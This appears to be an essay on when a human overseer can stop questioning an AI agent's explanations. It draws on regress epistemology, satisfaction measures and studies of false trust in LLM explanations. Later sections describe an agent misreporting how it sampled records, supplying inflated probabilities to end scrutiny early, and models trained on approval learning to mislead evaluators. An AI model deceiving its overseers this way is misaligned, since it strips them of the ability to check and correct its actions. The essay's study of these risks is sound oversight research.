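But a coherent story can be false. Bertrand Russell pointed out in 1906 that "Bishop Stubbs was hanged for murder" fits perfectly with a suitable set of other statements, although Stubbs died in his bed. Realistic novels are also coherent but untrue. Atkinson and Peijnenburg cite Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, who showed in 2003 that the more coherent of two systems isn't always the more likely to be true.

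The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the same weakness with a case in which a person who is reading and a person who is swimming exchange all their beliefs. Each system of beliefs is as coherent as before, but the reader now believes that he is swimming. Some coherentists reply that an acceptable system must include beliefs about what the person is experiencing. Philosophers disagree about whether this solves the problem.

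The corresponding rule would let the engineer stop once the agent's answer fits everything else she has reason to accept. A false answer can easily meet this rule, because a language model can write a sample report, a summary of the log and a rationale that agree in every detail. A second AI system's endorsement only adds to that agreement. Agreement is stronger evidence when the sources could have disagreed. If the agent can't edit the import log, and the complaints came in by post, then their agreement with the agent's account is real evidence.

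### Stopping with reasons in reserve

Almost nobody defended an endless chain of reasons until around 2000, when Peter Klein began to argue that it was the only acceptable option. He starts from two principles. The first is that a claim must not appear among its own supporting reasons, which rules out circular reasoning. The second is that every reason must have a further reason available to support it, which rules out bare assumptions. A chain that satisfies both must be infinite and never repeat.

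On Klein's view, an endless path of reasons must exist, but a person has to follow it only as far as the situation demands. This is his answer to the objection that nobody has time for infinitely many reasons. He agrees that people stop, and lists some causes: "We get tired. We have to eat. We have satisfied the enquirers. We die." But he distinguishes having reasons available from having gone through them. Most people have never thought about whether 366 + 71 = 437, but the sum is available to them because they can work it out when someone asks.

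It is harder to say where the justification comes from. Each reason is good only if the next one is, so the chain can seem to defer justification forever. John Post made this problem precise in 1980 by showing how to build an endless chain of reasons for any claim. To support the claim that the records are duplicates, one can pick an unrelated statement and offer as a reason "the statement is true, and if it is true then the records are duplicates". This reason entails the claim, and it can be supported in the same way with another statement, and so on without end. The method works just as well for the claim that the records are not duplicates, so the mere existence of such a chain can't justify either claim. Klein answers that the members of the chain must also be available as reasons, which Post's are not.

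A follower of Klein would tell the engineer to stop asking for reasons when the situation calls for no more, provided that another good reason is available if she wants it. She could test whether one is available by asking one more question than she needs to. But a language model almost always produces another answer, so getting one is very weak evidence that a good reason exists. She would still have to judge the answer itself. The rule also doesn't specify how far the situation requires her to go.

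### Letting a claim stand until someone challenges it

The remaining response to the regress is to deny that an unsupported claim is worthless. David Annis and Michael Williams defend different versions of the default-and-challenge view, which holds that people are entitled to many of their beliefs without first giving grounds for them. They owe a defence when somebody gives a reason for doubt. "How do you know?" is not a challenge if the person asking has no particular doubt in mind. Annis holds that a person has to be able to answer the real objections of a suitable group of objectors, and which group is suitable depends on the issue.

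Ludwig Wittgenstein anticipated this view in section 87 of the *Philosophical Investigations*. He imagines explaining that by "Moses" he means the man who led the Israelites out of Egypt. Someone could then ask what he means by "Egypt" and "Israelites", and could go on asking down to words like "red" and "dark". Wittgenstein thinks it a mistake to conclude that the first explanation has no support until all the others are given. For him, an explanation serves to remove or prevent a misunderstanding that would occur without it, not every misunderstanding he can imagine.

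Wittgenstein was writing about the meanings of words, so applying the remark to grounds for belief takes a further step. He took something like that step in *On Certainty*, where he writes, "A doubt without an end is not even a doubt". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with someone who doubts that a bird is a robin. She doubts it because she thinks she knows how robins fly and what colour they are, and she can use those same beliefs to work out how to settle the matter. If she gave up everything she believed about birds, she would also lose her reason for doubting.

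This describes how reasonable people argue about as well as any account does. It would let the engineer stop as soon as she had no specific reason to doubt the latest answer. The fact that twins can share an email address is a specific reason, but the general question "But how can anyone be sure?" is not.

The objection is that treating a belief as sound does not make it sound. One of Wittgenstein's examples of a belief that needs no justification was that nobody has ever been to the moon, which became false in 1969. Default assumptions about software may go out of date even faster, since one that was safe with last year's agent may not be safe with this year's.

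Raising a specific doubt takes knowledge, which an overseer may lack. The less she knows about customer databases, the fewer challenges occur to her and the sooner the rule lets her stop. It also matters who sets the default. For a deletion that nobody can undo, it would be reasonable to start from "leave the records alone" and require the agent to defend its claim.

### Fading foundations

None of these views specifies in numbers how far an overseer should go. *Fading Foundations* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg, 2017), whose first chapter is "The Regress Problem", comes much closer. It starts from the premise that a reason makes a claim more probable but need not guarantee it, which most epistemologists accept whatever they think of the trilemma.

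C. I. Lewis argued from 1929 onwards that this makes matters worse, because nothing can be probable unless something is certain. If one claim is probable only given a second, the second only given a third, and so on without end, he thought the probabilities must be multiplied together and the product falls to zero. Russell made the same argument in 1948. Hans Reichenbach pointed out to both that they had left out a term for the chance that a claim is true even though the reason given for it is false. Russell conceded the error in a letter. Lewis did not, and doubted that anyone could produce an endless series of this kind that settles on a value other than zero. Reichenbach seems never to have taken up the challenge before he died in 1953, but Atkinson and Peijnenburg do.

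Let *q* be the claim in question and *A*₁ the reason for it. Let *a* be the probability of *q* if *A*₁ is true, and *b* the probability of *q* if *A*₁ is false. For *A*₁ to count as support at all, *a* must be greater than *b*. Then

*P*(*q*) = *a* *P*(*A*₁) + *b*(1 − *P*(*A*₁)) = *b* + (*a* − *b*) *P*(*A*₁).

In the engineer's case, *q* might be the claim that the records are duplicates, and *A*₁ the claim that the agent's check of the sample was sound. Perhaps she would be 90% confident of *q* if the check was sound, so *a* = 0.9. Because she knows the import ran twice, she might still be 40% confident if the check was worthless, so *b* = 0.4.

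She doesn't know *P*(*A*₁), but *A*₁ rests on a further reason *A*₂. If the same two numbers hold at that link, she can substitute the formula into itself:

*P*(*q*) = *b* + *b*(*a* − *b*) + (*a* − *b*)² *P*(*A*₂).

After *n* links this becomes

*P*(*q*) = *b*[1 + (*a* − *b*) + … + (*a* − *b*)ⁿ⁻¹] + (*a* − *b*)ⁿ *P*(*A*ₙ).

Everything she doesn't know about the rest of the chain is now in *P*(*A*ₙ), which lies between 0 and 1, so it can move *P*(*q*) by at most (*a* − *b*)ⁿ. If *a* − *b* is less than 1, that amount shrinks with every link and vanishes in an endless chain. *P*(*q*) is then *b*/(1 − *a* + *b*), a definite number that doesn't depend on any starting point. The title *Fading Foundations* refers to this.

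How quickly the foundation fades depends on the conditional probabilities that link the chain. In one of the book's examples, a bacterium has a certain trait with probability 0.99 if its mother had it and 0.04 if she did not. The table compares this chain with the engineer's. Each range gives the lowest and highest values that *P*(*q*) could still take, whatever lies further down the chain.

| Links followed | *a* = 0.9, *b* = 0.4 | *a* = 0.99, *b* = 0.04 |
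|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 to 0.900 | 0.040 to 0.990 |
| 2 | 0.600 to 0.850 | 0.078 to 0.981 |
| 5 | 0.775 to 0.806 | 0.181 to 0.955 |
| 10 | 0.799 to 0.800 | 0.321 to 0.920 |
| 68 | 0.800 to 0.800 | 0.776 to 0.806 |

Both chains tend to 0.8. Reducing the remaining uncertainty to about 0.03 takes five of the looser links or 68 of the tighter ones.

The speed depends on the difference between *a* and *b*, which measures how much each claim depends on the one beneath it, so the chain with 0.99 is slower even though its support looks stronger. In the loose chain, a claim has a fair chance of being true even if the stated reason for it is false, so every link adds some support that doesn't come from the claim beneath. Atkinson and Peijnenburg compare this to an endless line of people passing buckets of water to a fire. If each bucket can be filled only by the next person along, no water ever arrives,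 but a shower of rain somewhere along the line would fill a few.

So an overseer must follow a chain further when its claims depend tightly on one another. Agents' technical arguments are often like this. For example, a deletion is safe if and only if the backup is complete, and the backup is complete if and only if last night's job finished. If the dependence is perfect, then *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and *P*(*q*) equals *P*(*A*ₙ) however long the chain is. The influence of *A*ₙ then doesn't fade, so the sceptic's original problem returns.

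Something similar can happen when the numbers differ from link to link. The bound is then the product of all the differences, and if the links approach perfect dependence quickly enough, this product does not shrink to zero. In one of the book's examples it approaches one half, so a claim infinitely far away would still matter considerably. Atkinson and Peijnenburg call such chains exceptional, but they may be less so in computer systems.

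The resulting rule improves on Klein's. The engineer first decides how much uncertainty she can tolerate, say 0.05, and then follows the chain until the product of the differences falls below that. She doesn't need to know how long the chain is or whether the last claim is true. She can even stop at a doubtful claim if it is so far down the chain that its truth hardly matters. This differs from the view of philosophers who say that reasons run out at what is perfectly clear, since under this rule an obvious claim may still matter too much to leave unexamined.

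The rule is for deciding when to stop asking, not when to approve. At 0.8, the claim still has a one in five chance of being false, and an engineer who reaches that figure after five links may well have a good reason to refuse. If *a* were 0.6 and *b* were 0.1, the influence of distant links would fade just as fast, but the probability would settle at 0.2. Following a chain further can also lower her confidence. In the bacterium's case, if the most distant ancestor has the trait with probability 0.95, the probability for the descendant starts at about 0.94 and falls towards 0.8 as the chain gets longer.

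### Who supplies the numbers?

This arithmetic assumes that *a* and *b* are known. For the bacteria, laboratory staff can count how many daughters of each kind of mother have the trait. The engineer has no such counts for the agent's claims, and the easiest way to get estimates of *a* and *b* is to ask the agent.

Suppose it tells her that *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.4, and she stops after five links, confident that *P*(*q*) is close to 0.8. If *b* is really 0.05, the chain tends to about 0.33, and further links could still change the answer by up to 0.44. She would have stopped too early, even though her calculation seemed to justify it. The agent could mislead her in this way without lying about the records, just by overstating how likely its claims would be to hold if the reasons for them failed.

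The bound limits how much an unknown probability further down can matter while the numbers at the links stay the same. What the engineer discovers there could still matter more, because a distant claim sometimes affects *q* directly as well as through the claims in between. Atkinson and Peijnenburg mention a medical example in which birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly but also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which carries its own risk of thrombosis. Their theorem holds with or without such direct effects because it concerns only the overall probability of *q*. It doesn't cover how that probability changes when an overseer learns that a particular claim is false. If the engineer discovers that the agent checked its sample by comparing the same two fields again, a link near the top is far weaker than she thought, and she has to redo the calculation.

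Critics have objected more generally that the conditional probabilities also need support. Atkinson and Peijnenburg raise this objection themselves when they ask what distinguishes their chains from a fairy tale or a liar's schemes. They answer that in a good chain the conditional probabilities come from observation and experiment. They add that they are not trying to refute a sceptic who doubts all observation.

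Atkinson and Peijnenburg also deny that they have merely replaced one foundation with infinitely many. A traditional foundation is a claim that something is the case, whereas a conditional probability only tells us what to expect if something else is the case, and anyone may question it in turn. If someone does, we treat "*A*₁ makes *q* probable" as a claim with its own reason, *B*₁, and work out *a* from how probable *q* is when *A*₁ and *B*₁ are both true and when *A*₁ is true but *B*₁ is false. We can do the same for *b*. The chain then becomes a branching network. Under some simplifying assumptions, such as using the same numbers throughout, they prove that the influence of distant claims fades in the network too, and they see strong indications that this remains true without those assumptions.

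Other philosophers think this result is compatible with foundationalism. Roche (2018), in *Foundationalism with infinite regresses of probabilistic support*, argues that foundationalism has room for infinite regresses of this sort. *A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification* accepts that infinitely many conditional probabilities might justify an unconditional one, and finds this consistent with foundationalism. *Infinite Epistemic Regress and Internalism* goes further and argues that Atkinson and Peijnenburg fail to address the traditional problem at all. Atkinson and Peijnenburg decline to argue over the label, and say they have no objection to a foundationalism that lets conditional probabilities supply the evidence.

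For an overseer, what a chain of reasons is called matters less than whether the agent is lying. Atkinson and Peijnenburg distinguish an honest chain from a dishonest one by where its numbers come from, which the overseer can't see if the agent supplies them. Extending the network doesn't help if the agent supplies the new numbers too. Fading makes the claims at the far end of a chain unimportant, but it doesn't protect the links near the top, where a false number does the most damage.

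She also has to understand what the numbers are about. Podlaskowski and Smith (2014), in *Probabilistic regresses and the availability problem for infinitism*, imagine Carl, who is brilliant at calculating conditional probabilities but can't grasp some of the concepts in the corresponding reasons. He can work out the probability of a claim, yet he hardly seems justified in believing it. Atkinson and Peijnenburg agree, and reply that they never took calculation to be sufficient for justification. An engineer who copies two figures from the agent into a formula is not much better off than Carl.

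She most needs the figures for the first few links, and she can get some of them without the agent. If the company keeps backups of past deletions, she can find the cases in which the agent's stated reason was false and count how often its claim about the records was still true. That gives her an estimate of *b* for the first link. If the claim was nearly always false in those cases, *b* is close to zero, and she should expect to ask many more questions.

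## Stopping when the overseer feels satisfied

The simplest stopping rule is for the AI to stop explaining when the overseer feels satisfied. Most people stop asking "why?" when an answer feels good enough, and few overseers will work out conditional probabilities before they approve a deletion.

### Why her own verdict might be enough

An account of the import log that enlightens a database specialist may mean nothing to a manager. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) argue in *Metrics for Explainable AI* that whether a statement explains anything depends on the listener's needs, existing knowledge and goals. They therefore distinguish an explanation's goodness, which outsiders can judge by checking it for such qualities as clarity and precision, from satisfaction, which is how far users feel that they understand the system. An explanation can score well for goodness and still leave its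 user confused.

The earlier point about contrasts also supports the rule. If the engineer asks "why delete?" and means "why delete rather than merge?", only she knows that. She can tell at once that an answer about storage costs doesn't address her question, while an outside judge might think it excellent. The rule is also easy to apply, since it needs no data on the agent's past record, and it leaves the decision with the person who will have to answer for it.

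These arguments show that the overseer is a good judge of whether an answer addressed her question. The rule also requires her to judge well whether she now understands the matter, an ability psychologists can test.

### The satisfaction scale

Researchers usually measure satisfaction with a questionnaire that Hoffman and colleagues designed. Users rate eight statements from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly), including that the explanation is satisfying, has sufficient detail, seems complete, is useful to their goals, and lets them judge when to trust the system. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) uses the scale, and *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) uses a German translation. An engineer who wanted to apply the rule strictly could stop once she agreed with all eight statements.

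To check the scale, Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of researchers in explainable AI whether each draft statement was needed for measuring satisfaction. They dropped a ninth statement, about irrelevant details, because many people found it confusing. They then had eight volunteers rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00. The gap is large, but with so few people it fell short of the usual standard of statistical significance (*p* < 0.08). (Eight five-point statements can yield at most 40 points, so the volunteers may have been using the nine-statement draft.)

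The bad explanations in this test were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some false statements. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the scale can detect an explanation that is fluent and relevant but empty. Hoffman and colleagues hypothesize that satisfying explanations help people form an accurate picture of a system. They don't claim that satisfaction proves understanding, and they recommend measuring people's picture of the system separately.

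### The illusion of explanatory depth

Psychologists questioned how well people judge their own understanding long before explainable AI. In the classic experiments by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, described in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood how 48 things worked, such as a zip and a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings were lower than at the start. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

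One possible reason is that people answer an easier question than the one they face. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that they confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Someone pairing a phone with a speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants to know what to press, not how radio waves work. The engineer could similarly mistake knowing why the agent deletes duplicates for knowing how it decides what counts as a duplicate.

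According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, learners seem especially prone to overestimate their understanding when somebody is explaining something to them. Because they follow what happens, they assume they also understand the mechanism. The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that the sense of understanding often comes from hindsight and overconfidence, and so is poor evidence that an explanation is good.

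*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may feel they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI, and predicts that this illusion will grow as such sources improve. An agent that always has another answer ready is such a source. This prediction complicates Klein's view that a person need only have further reasons available, because having them available may feel much the same as understanding them.

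Still, Rozenblit and Keil asked about household objects that people thought they already understood, so their result bears only indirectly on satisfaction with a new explanation. A 2021 experiment by Chromik, Eiband and colleagues is more directly relevant. As Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) summarise it in *Beyond Satisfaction*, participants saw explanations of an AI system's individual decisions, but these explanations were not sufficient for understanding the system. Participants still overrated their understanding, especially if they knew little about the subject, and their ratings dropped after they took a test. So an overseer may feel satisfied when she reads the agent's answer but no longer feel satisfied a minute later, when she tries to use it.

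### Reasons that add nothing

If an overseer's satisfaction depends on the form of an explanation, then an explanation that has the right form but adds no information should also satisfy them. Psychologists call such explanations placebic. The agent's claim that it chose certain records "because these records met the deletion criteria" is nearly placebic.

The term comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a copying machine at a New York university and asked to go first. The experimenter gave some people no reason, some a real reason ("because I'm in a rush"), and others the reason "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone at a copying machine. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and big if the experimenter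 had more.

| | No reason | Placebic reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed to a small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Agreed to a big favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for a small favour but had no effect for a big one. Langer and colleagues concluded that people agree out of habit when a favour comes with a reason, and start listening to the reason only when complying takes some effort.

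This experiment is weak evidence that any reason will do, though writers on persuasion still cite it as proof. The groups that heard a small request had only 15 or 16 people each, so the jump from 60% to 93% is a difference of five people. *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, calculates that this jump is just over two standard errors, in a study that offered many possible comparisons. Folkes's partial replication, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), did not reproduce the result, although it changed the wording of some requests. Langer and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that people are sometimes mindless.

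The copier study's distinction between small and big favours would matter for oversight if it held up. The study classed a favour as small or big by how much it inconvenienced the person granting it. Approving a deletion would be a small favour by that measure, because it takes the engineer one click, while refusing may mean an afternoon of checking. The engineer might therefore not listen carefully, even with 40,000 records at stake.

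Researchers have since tried placebic explanations with AI systems, and Shymanski and colleagues review the results. In a 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues, placebic reasons raised people's trust in a system that recommended healthy choices as much as real reasons did. Pias and colleagues found that placebic explanations made people agree more with an AI classifier. In contrast, Nourani and colleagues found that meaningful highlights on an image affected people's confidence differently from meaningless ones, and Liu found that placebic explanations increased trust only when people thought they came from a human. These results show that some people sometimes accept placebic reasons from a machine, but they don't support a general law that people accept any reason it gives.

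### When to claim a pension

Shymanski and colleagues then ran a larger experiment that measured satisfaction and learning together. They recruited 189 people in the United States and split them into three groups of 63. Participants chose the age at which imaginary people should start claiming Social Security, the American state pension, to receive the most money over their lifetimes. They saw each imaginary person's marital status, age, lifespan and basic pension amount. Almost none of the participants knew much about the subject.

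Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the best answer after each. One group saw only the answer. A second group also saw a placebic explanation from an AI agent, for example that claiming at 70 brings this person the most benefit in the long run. A third group instead saw an informative explanation from the agent, for example that this person will live long and should therefore claim later to get higher monthly payments. The researchers wrote both kinds of explanation. Everyone then answered ten test cases without explanations, with a cash bonus for accuracy.

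On the test, people who had read informative explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average. The placebic group missed it by 3.05 years and the group without explanations by 2.87, so placebic explanations had no measurable benefit. The half-year gap between the informative and placebic groups is statistically significant (*p* = 0.0025) but not very large. The informative group's lead over the group without explanations is less certain, because it was significant for the bonus they earned (*p* = 0.036) but not for the average error (*p* = 0.073).

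The participants then gave three ratings of their experience on seven-point scales. According to the paper's summary, users found both kinds of explanation equally satisfying, but only one of the three ratings supports this.

- Satisfaction with the agent was the same in both groups to within half a point, and a statistical test for equivalence confirmed it, though only just (*p* = 0.048).
- For the agent's explanatory power, the test showed neither a difference (*p* = 0.091) nor an equivalence (*p* = 0.416), so the question is open.
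- Satisfaction with the practice session was similarly inconclusive.

Two of the three statements that make up "satisfaction with the agent" are about whether the participant enjoyed the agent or enjoyed working with it. Explanatory power covers whether the explanations helped the participant understand. It is therefore not very surprising that two equally polite agents were equally enjoyable. The experiment does show that liking an agent is no sign of having learned from it, since satisfaction had almost no correlation with participants' error on the test (*r* = −0.07).

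The other two ratings did correlate with performance. People with smaller errors were more satisfied with the practice session (*r* = −0.39) and thought the agent's explanations more powerful (*r* = −0.32). But participants gave these ratings after a test that had shown them their error and bonus on every case, so they may have been reporting their results rather than sensing how much they had understood. An engineer who has to approve a deletion doesn't have that feedback when she decides, so these correlations may not support the rule in her case.

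### Half of the answers wrong

An overseer's main problem is to tell good proposals from bad ones, and Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how explanations affect that. They showed people answers by an AI model to problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from India's hardest engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished secondary school, so they could follow an argument about such a problem but mostly couldn't solve one. Each judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people, who saw:

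- the answer alone;
- the answer with a one-sided explanation of why it was correct, which a second model had written afterwards;
- the answer with the first model's reasoning trace, the long working text that it produced before answering;
- the answer with a summary of that trace;
- the answer with a for-and-against explanation, in which the second model gave reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might not.

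| Shown with the answer | Answers judged correct | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Judgements that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| One-sided explanation | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% |
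| For and against | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

The paper defines "false trust" as the share of wrong answers among those that people accepted. It was highest in the group that saw no explanation, even though the paper warns against explanations. Out of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, people with no explanation accepted about 60 right ones and 54 wrong ones, so 47% of what they accepted was wrong. People with a one-sided explanation accepted about 74 right ones and 58 wrong ones, or 44% wrong. They had less false trust despite accepting more wrong answers, because they also accepted many more right ones. For an overseer whose mistakes can't be undone, the number of wrong proposals she accepts probably matters more than their share.

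The paper's table doesn't support its abstract, which describes reasoning traces and one-sided explanations as persuasive without being informative, and says only the for-and-against explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the reasoning trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw no explanation, and no more of the wrong ones. They judged answers correctly as often as the for-and-against group, but that group made the dangerous mistake of accepting a wrong answer less often and the safe mistake of rejecting a right one more often.

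Few of these gaps are statistically firm. Palod and colleagues compared each group only with the for-and-against group. People with one-sided explanations were significantly more likely to accept a wrong answer (odds 1.73 times as high, *p* = 0.017), and people with no explanation were significantly less often correct overall (*p* = 0.032). On wrong answers alone, the for-and-against group did not differ significantly from the group with no explanation (*p* = 0.156). The paper has no test of the rise in acceptance from 57.3% to 66.0%. Treating all the judgements as independent gives that 8.7-point rise a standard error of about 5 points, so chance could explain it. The rise in accepted wrong answers, from 54.2% to 58.0%, is smaller than its own standard error.

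The evidence on satisfaction itself is clearer. After each judgement, participants said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, 72.4% of the for-and-against ones, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the reasoning traces. The for-and-against figure differs significantly from each of the others. Some participants may have taken the question to mean whether the text helped them follow the solution. Even so, they gave the highest ratings to the one-sided explanations, which could not have shown how the model reached its answer. A different model wrote those explanations after being given only the question and the answer and told to explain why the answer was correct. The reasoning traces, which were rated lowest, did come from the model that answered, though researchers dispute how faithfully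 such traces reflect what drives a model's answer.

When people found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, although only half of all the answers were right. When they didn't, they accepted it 35.6% of the time. They judged the answer correctly in 55.8% of cases where they found the trace helpful and 66.7% of cases where they did not. With one-sided explanations, they were more accurate when they found the explanation helpful (59.6%) than when they didn't (50.0%). These subgroups are small, and since participants judged the answer first, they may have called a trace helpful because they already believed its conclusion. Still, an overseer's feeling that an explanation helped is a poor guide to when to stop, because it went with worse judgement for reasoning traces and better judgement for one-sided explanations.

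Palod and colleagues deliberately made half of the answers wrong. With an agent that is nearly always right, people who trust everything would seldom be wrong, and the groups would differ little. The models they used (DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and GPT-4o-mini) were also well behind the best ones by 2026. Better models may write better explanations, or more persuasive ones.

### Hearing both sides

The for-and-against explanation is the most promising idea in the study, since an engineer could ask any agent for one. In the example Palod and colleagues give, the model answers a calculus problem correctly. The case against the answer lists possible mistakes, such as forgetting to halve a result, but identifies none in the solution. An attentive reader might take this as a good sign, because the best objection was that mistakes are possible.

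But she shouldn't dismiss every such objection. "Two customers might share an email address" is also only a possibility until someone checks, and it would have led the engineer to the twins. A case against the deletion gives her something to look for, which an argument in favour rarely does. A sensible amendment to the rule would be to count her satisfaction only after she has read the case against. On this evidence, the amendment is better than hearing only one side, but the study does not establish that it protects her from wrong answers better than reading no explanation.

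### AI-written explanations of charts

Current models can easily raise people's sense of understanding. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026), 128 participants viewed seven charts and images of the sort specialists use to show what influenced a model's prediction, such as which of a patient's measurements raised the predicted risk of death. They saw each one twice, once alone and once with an explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol, and rated their agreement with two statements from 1 to 5. With the explanation, agreement that they understood how the predictive model worked rose from 3.61 to 3.96, and agreement that they trusted its prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01.

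Both effects are highly statistically significant (*p* < 0.001). Understanding ratings rose for all seven images, and an earlier round with 63 people and an older model gave similar results. The gains were largest among people who seldom used such tools. People whose sense of understanding rose more also tended to gain more trust, and in the statistical analysis the rise in their sense of understanding accounted for nearly all of the increase in trust.

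The study didn't test understanding, so none of this shows that anyone understood more. Truss and colleagues acknowledge this and say their results fit two readings equally well. The text may have helped people understand the charts, or a logical-sounding explanation may have created an illusion of understanding.

Some of the added trust may have had nothing to do with understanding. The model had instructions to include any accuracy improvements from the original research, so the text beside a picture of a circuit board ended with the finding that such pictures had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That is a fair reason to trust the system, but it doesn't explain how the system works. An overseer who reads a similar text may become more confident and believe this is because she now understands the system.

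### What satisfaction tracks, and for whom

In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), people rated explanations that say what would have to change for an outcome to be different. They rated the explanations they found satisfying as feasible, consistent, complete and trustworthy, and as neither too simple nor too complex. But these ratings are impressions. Although a reader can tell whether an explanation contradicts itself, she can't tell whether it is complete unless she knows what it ought to contain.

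How reliable the feeling of satisfaction is therefore depends heavily on the overseer's knowledge. Shymanski and colleagues cite evidence that subjective ratings of an explanation are more informative when they come from experts in the task. Palod and colleagues found a similar pattern among participants given a one-sided explanation. When participants said they already knew how to solve the problem, 76.9% of their judgements were correct, though this figure is rough because few people claimed to know. When they said they didn't know how, 51.2% were correct, about what guessing would achieve. The rule works best for people who could have checked the answer themselves, which an overseer usually can't do.

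The overseer is still the best judge of whether an answer addresses her question. If she asks why the agent didn't merge the records and it tells her about storage costs, her dissatisfaction is a good reason to ask again. It could therefore be reasonable to require her satisfaction before the explanation stops. But if the agent replies that merging would have mixed up two billing histories, she may be rightly satisfied that the answer is relevant without knowing whether the histories differ.

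## Whether a capable model can game satisfaction

So far, the weakness of satisfaction has been on the overseer's side, since she can mistake a fluent explanation for one she has understood. Matters may get worse if her satisfaction also shapes the system that writes the explanations. A system is gaming a measure when it meets the measure without achieving what the measure was meant to show. The argument that capable models will game satisfaction has four premises:

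1. The chain ends when the overseer is satisfied.
2. Training or use rewards the model when the chain ends in approval.
3. Some of the answers that satisfy her are false or empty.
4. A more capable model finds more of those answers.

If all four are true, her satisfaction becomes weaker evidence as models become more capable.

If an overseer follows the simple rule, the chain ends with her satisfaction by definition. She can make that premise false by adding a condition, such as running one query of her own before approving any deletion. The other premises are about how models and people behave, and the evidence for them is uneven.

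### Intent, instruction and selection

Suppose the agent tells the engineer that it drew its 500 matches at random, when it took the first 500 in the file. This could happen in three different ways.

The agent might intend to deceive her, misreporting how it took the sample despite having a record of it, because a truthful answer would put the approval at risk. Or someone might have told it to deceive her. For example, a contractor who earns a fee for every deleted record might have added an instruction to defend all deletions. Or training might have selected for approval. If people approved more often when an explanation mentioned a random sample, training would have strengthened the habit of mentioning one, whether or not the agent had taken one. This could happen without anyone having a bad motive.

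Selection can also happen outside training. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Explainable AI* (2025) that research on explainable AI provides ideal conditions for deceptive explanations, because it looks to the social sciences for the kinds of explanation people accept, even if they learn little from them. A designer who keeps the format users like best may never check whether it helped them find mistakes.

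### Does training on approval produce misleading answers?

The usual way to train a model on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a sample of the model's outputs, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and training adjusts the first model to score well with the second. If the judges tend to approve a certain kind of mistake, the training rewards that mistake.

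The best-known test is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). People judged a model's outputs from before and after RLHF, without being told which version they were seeing. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Another 35 people had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a long passage, and were also shown the model's argument for that answer. The reading experiment had two versions, one using a reward model trained on general preferences between chatbots' replies and the other using one trained on people's verdicts about this kind of question.

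| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, verdicts on similar answers | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |

Approval of the programs rose by 14.3 percentage points while the share of correct programs barely changed. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so the rise wasn't due to laziness. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote.

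Nobody rated any programs during the training, although people cite this as a finding about human feedback. Wen and colleagues had found in a pilot that evaluators relied on a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward was a fair stand-in for human ratings, since it correlated with human verdicts almost as strongly as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with one another (0.59 and 0.63). But the programming result comes from ten evaluators, nine of whom did worse after the model was trained, and it is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.049).

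In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) have since cast serious doubt on the reading results. They found that the experiment's code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained, and that the reward model didn't receive the passage at all. A model trained this way can't learn to be right, so it can only learn to sound more convincing. When they reran the training, their model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

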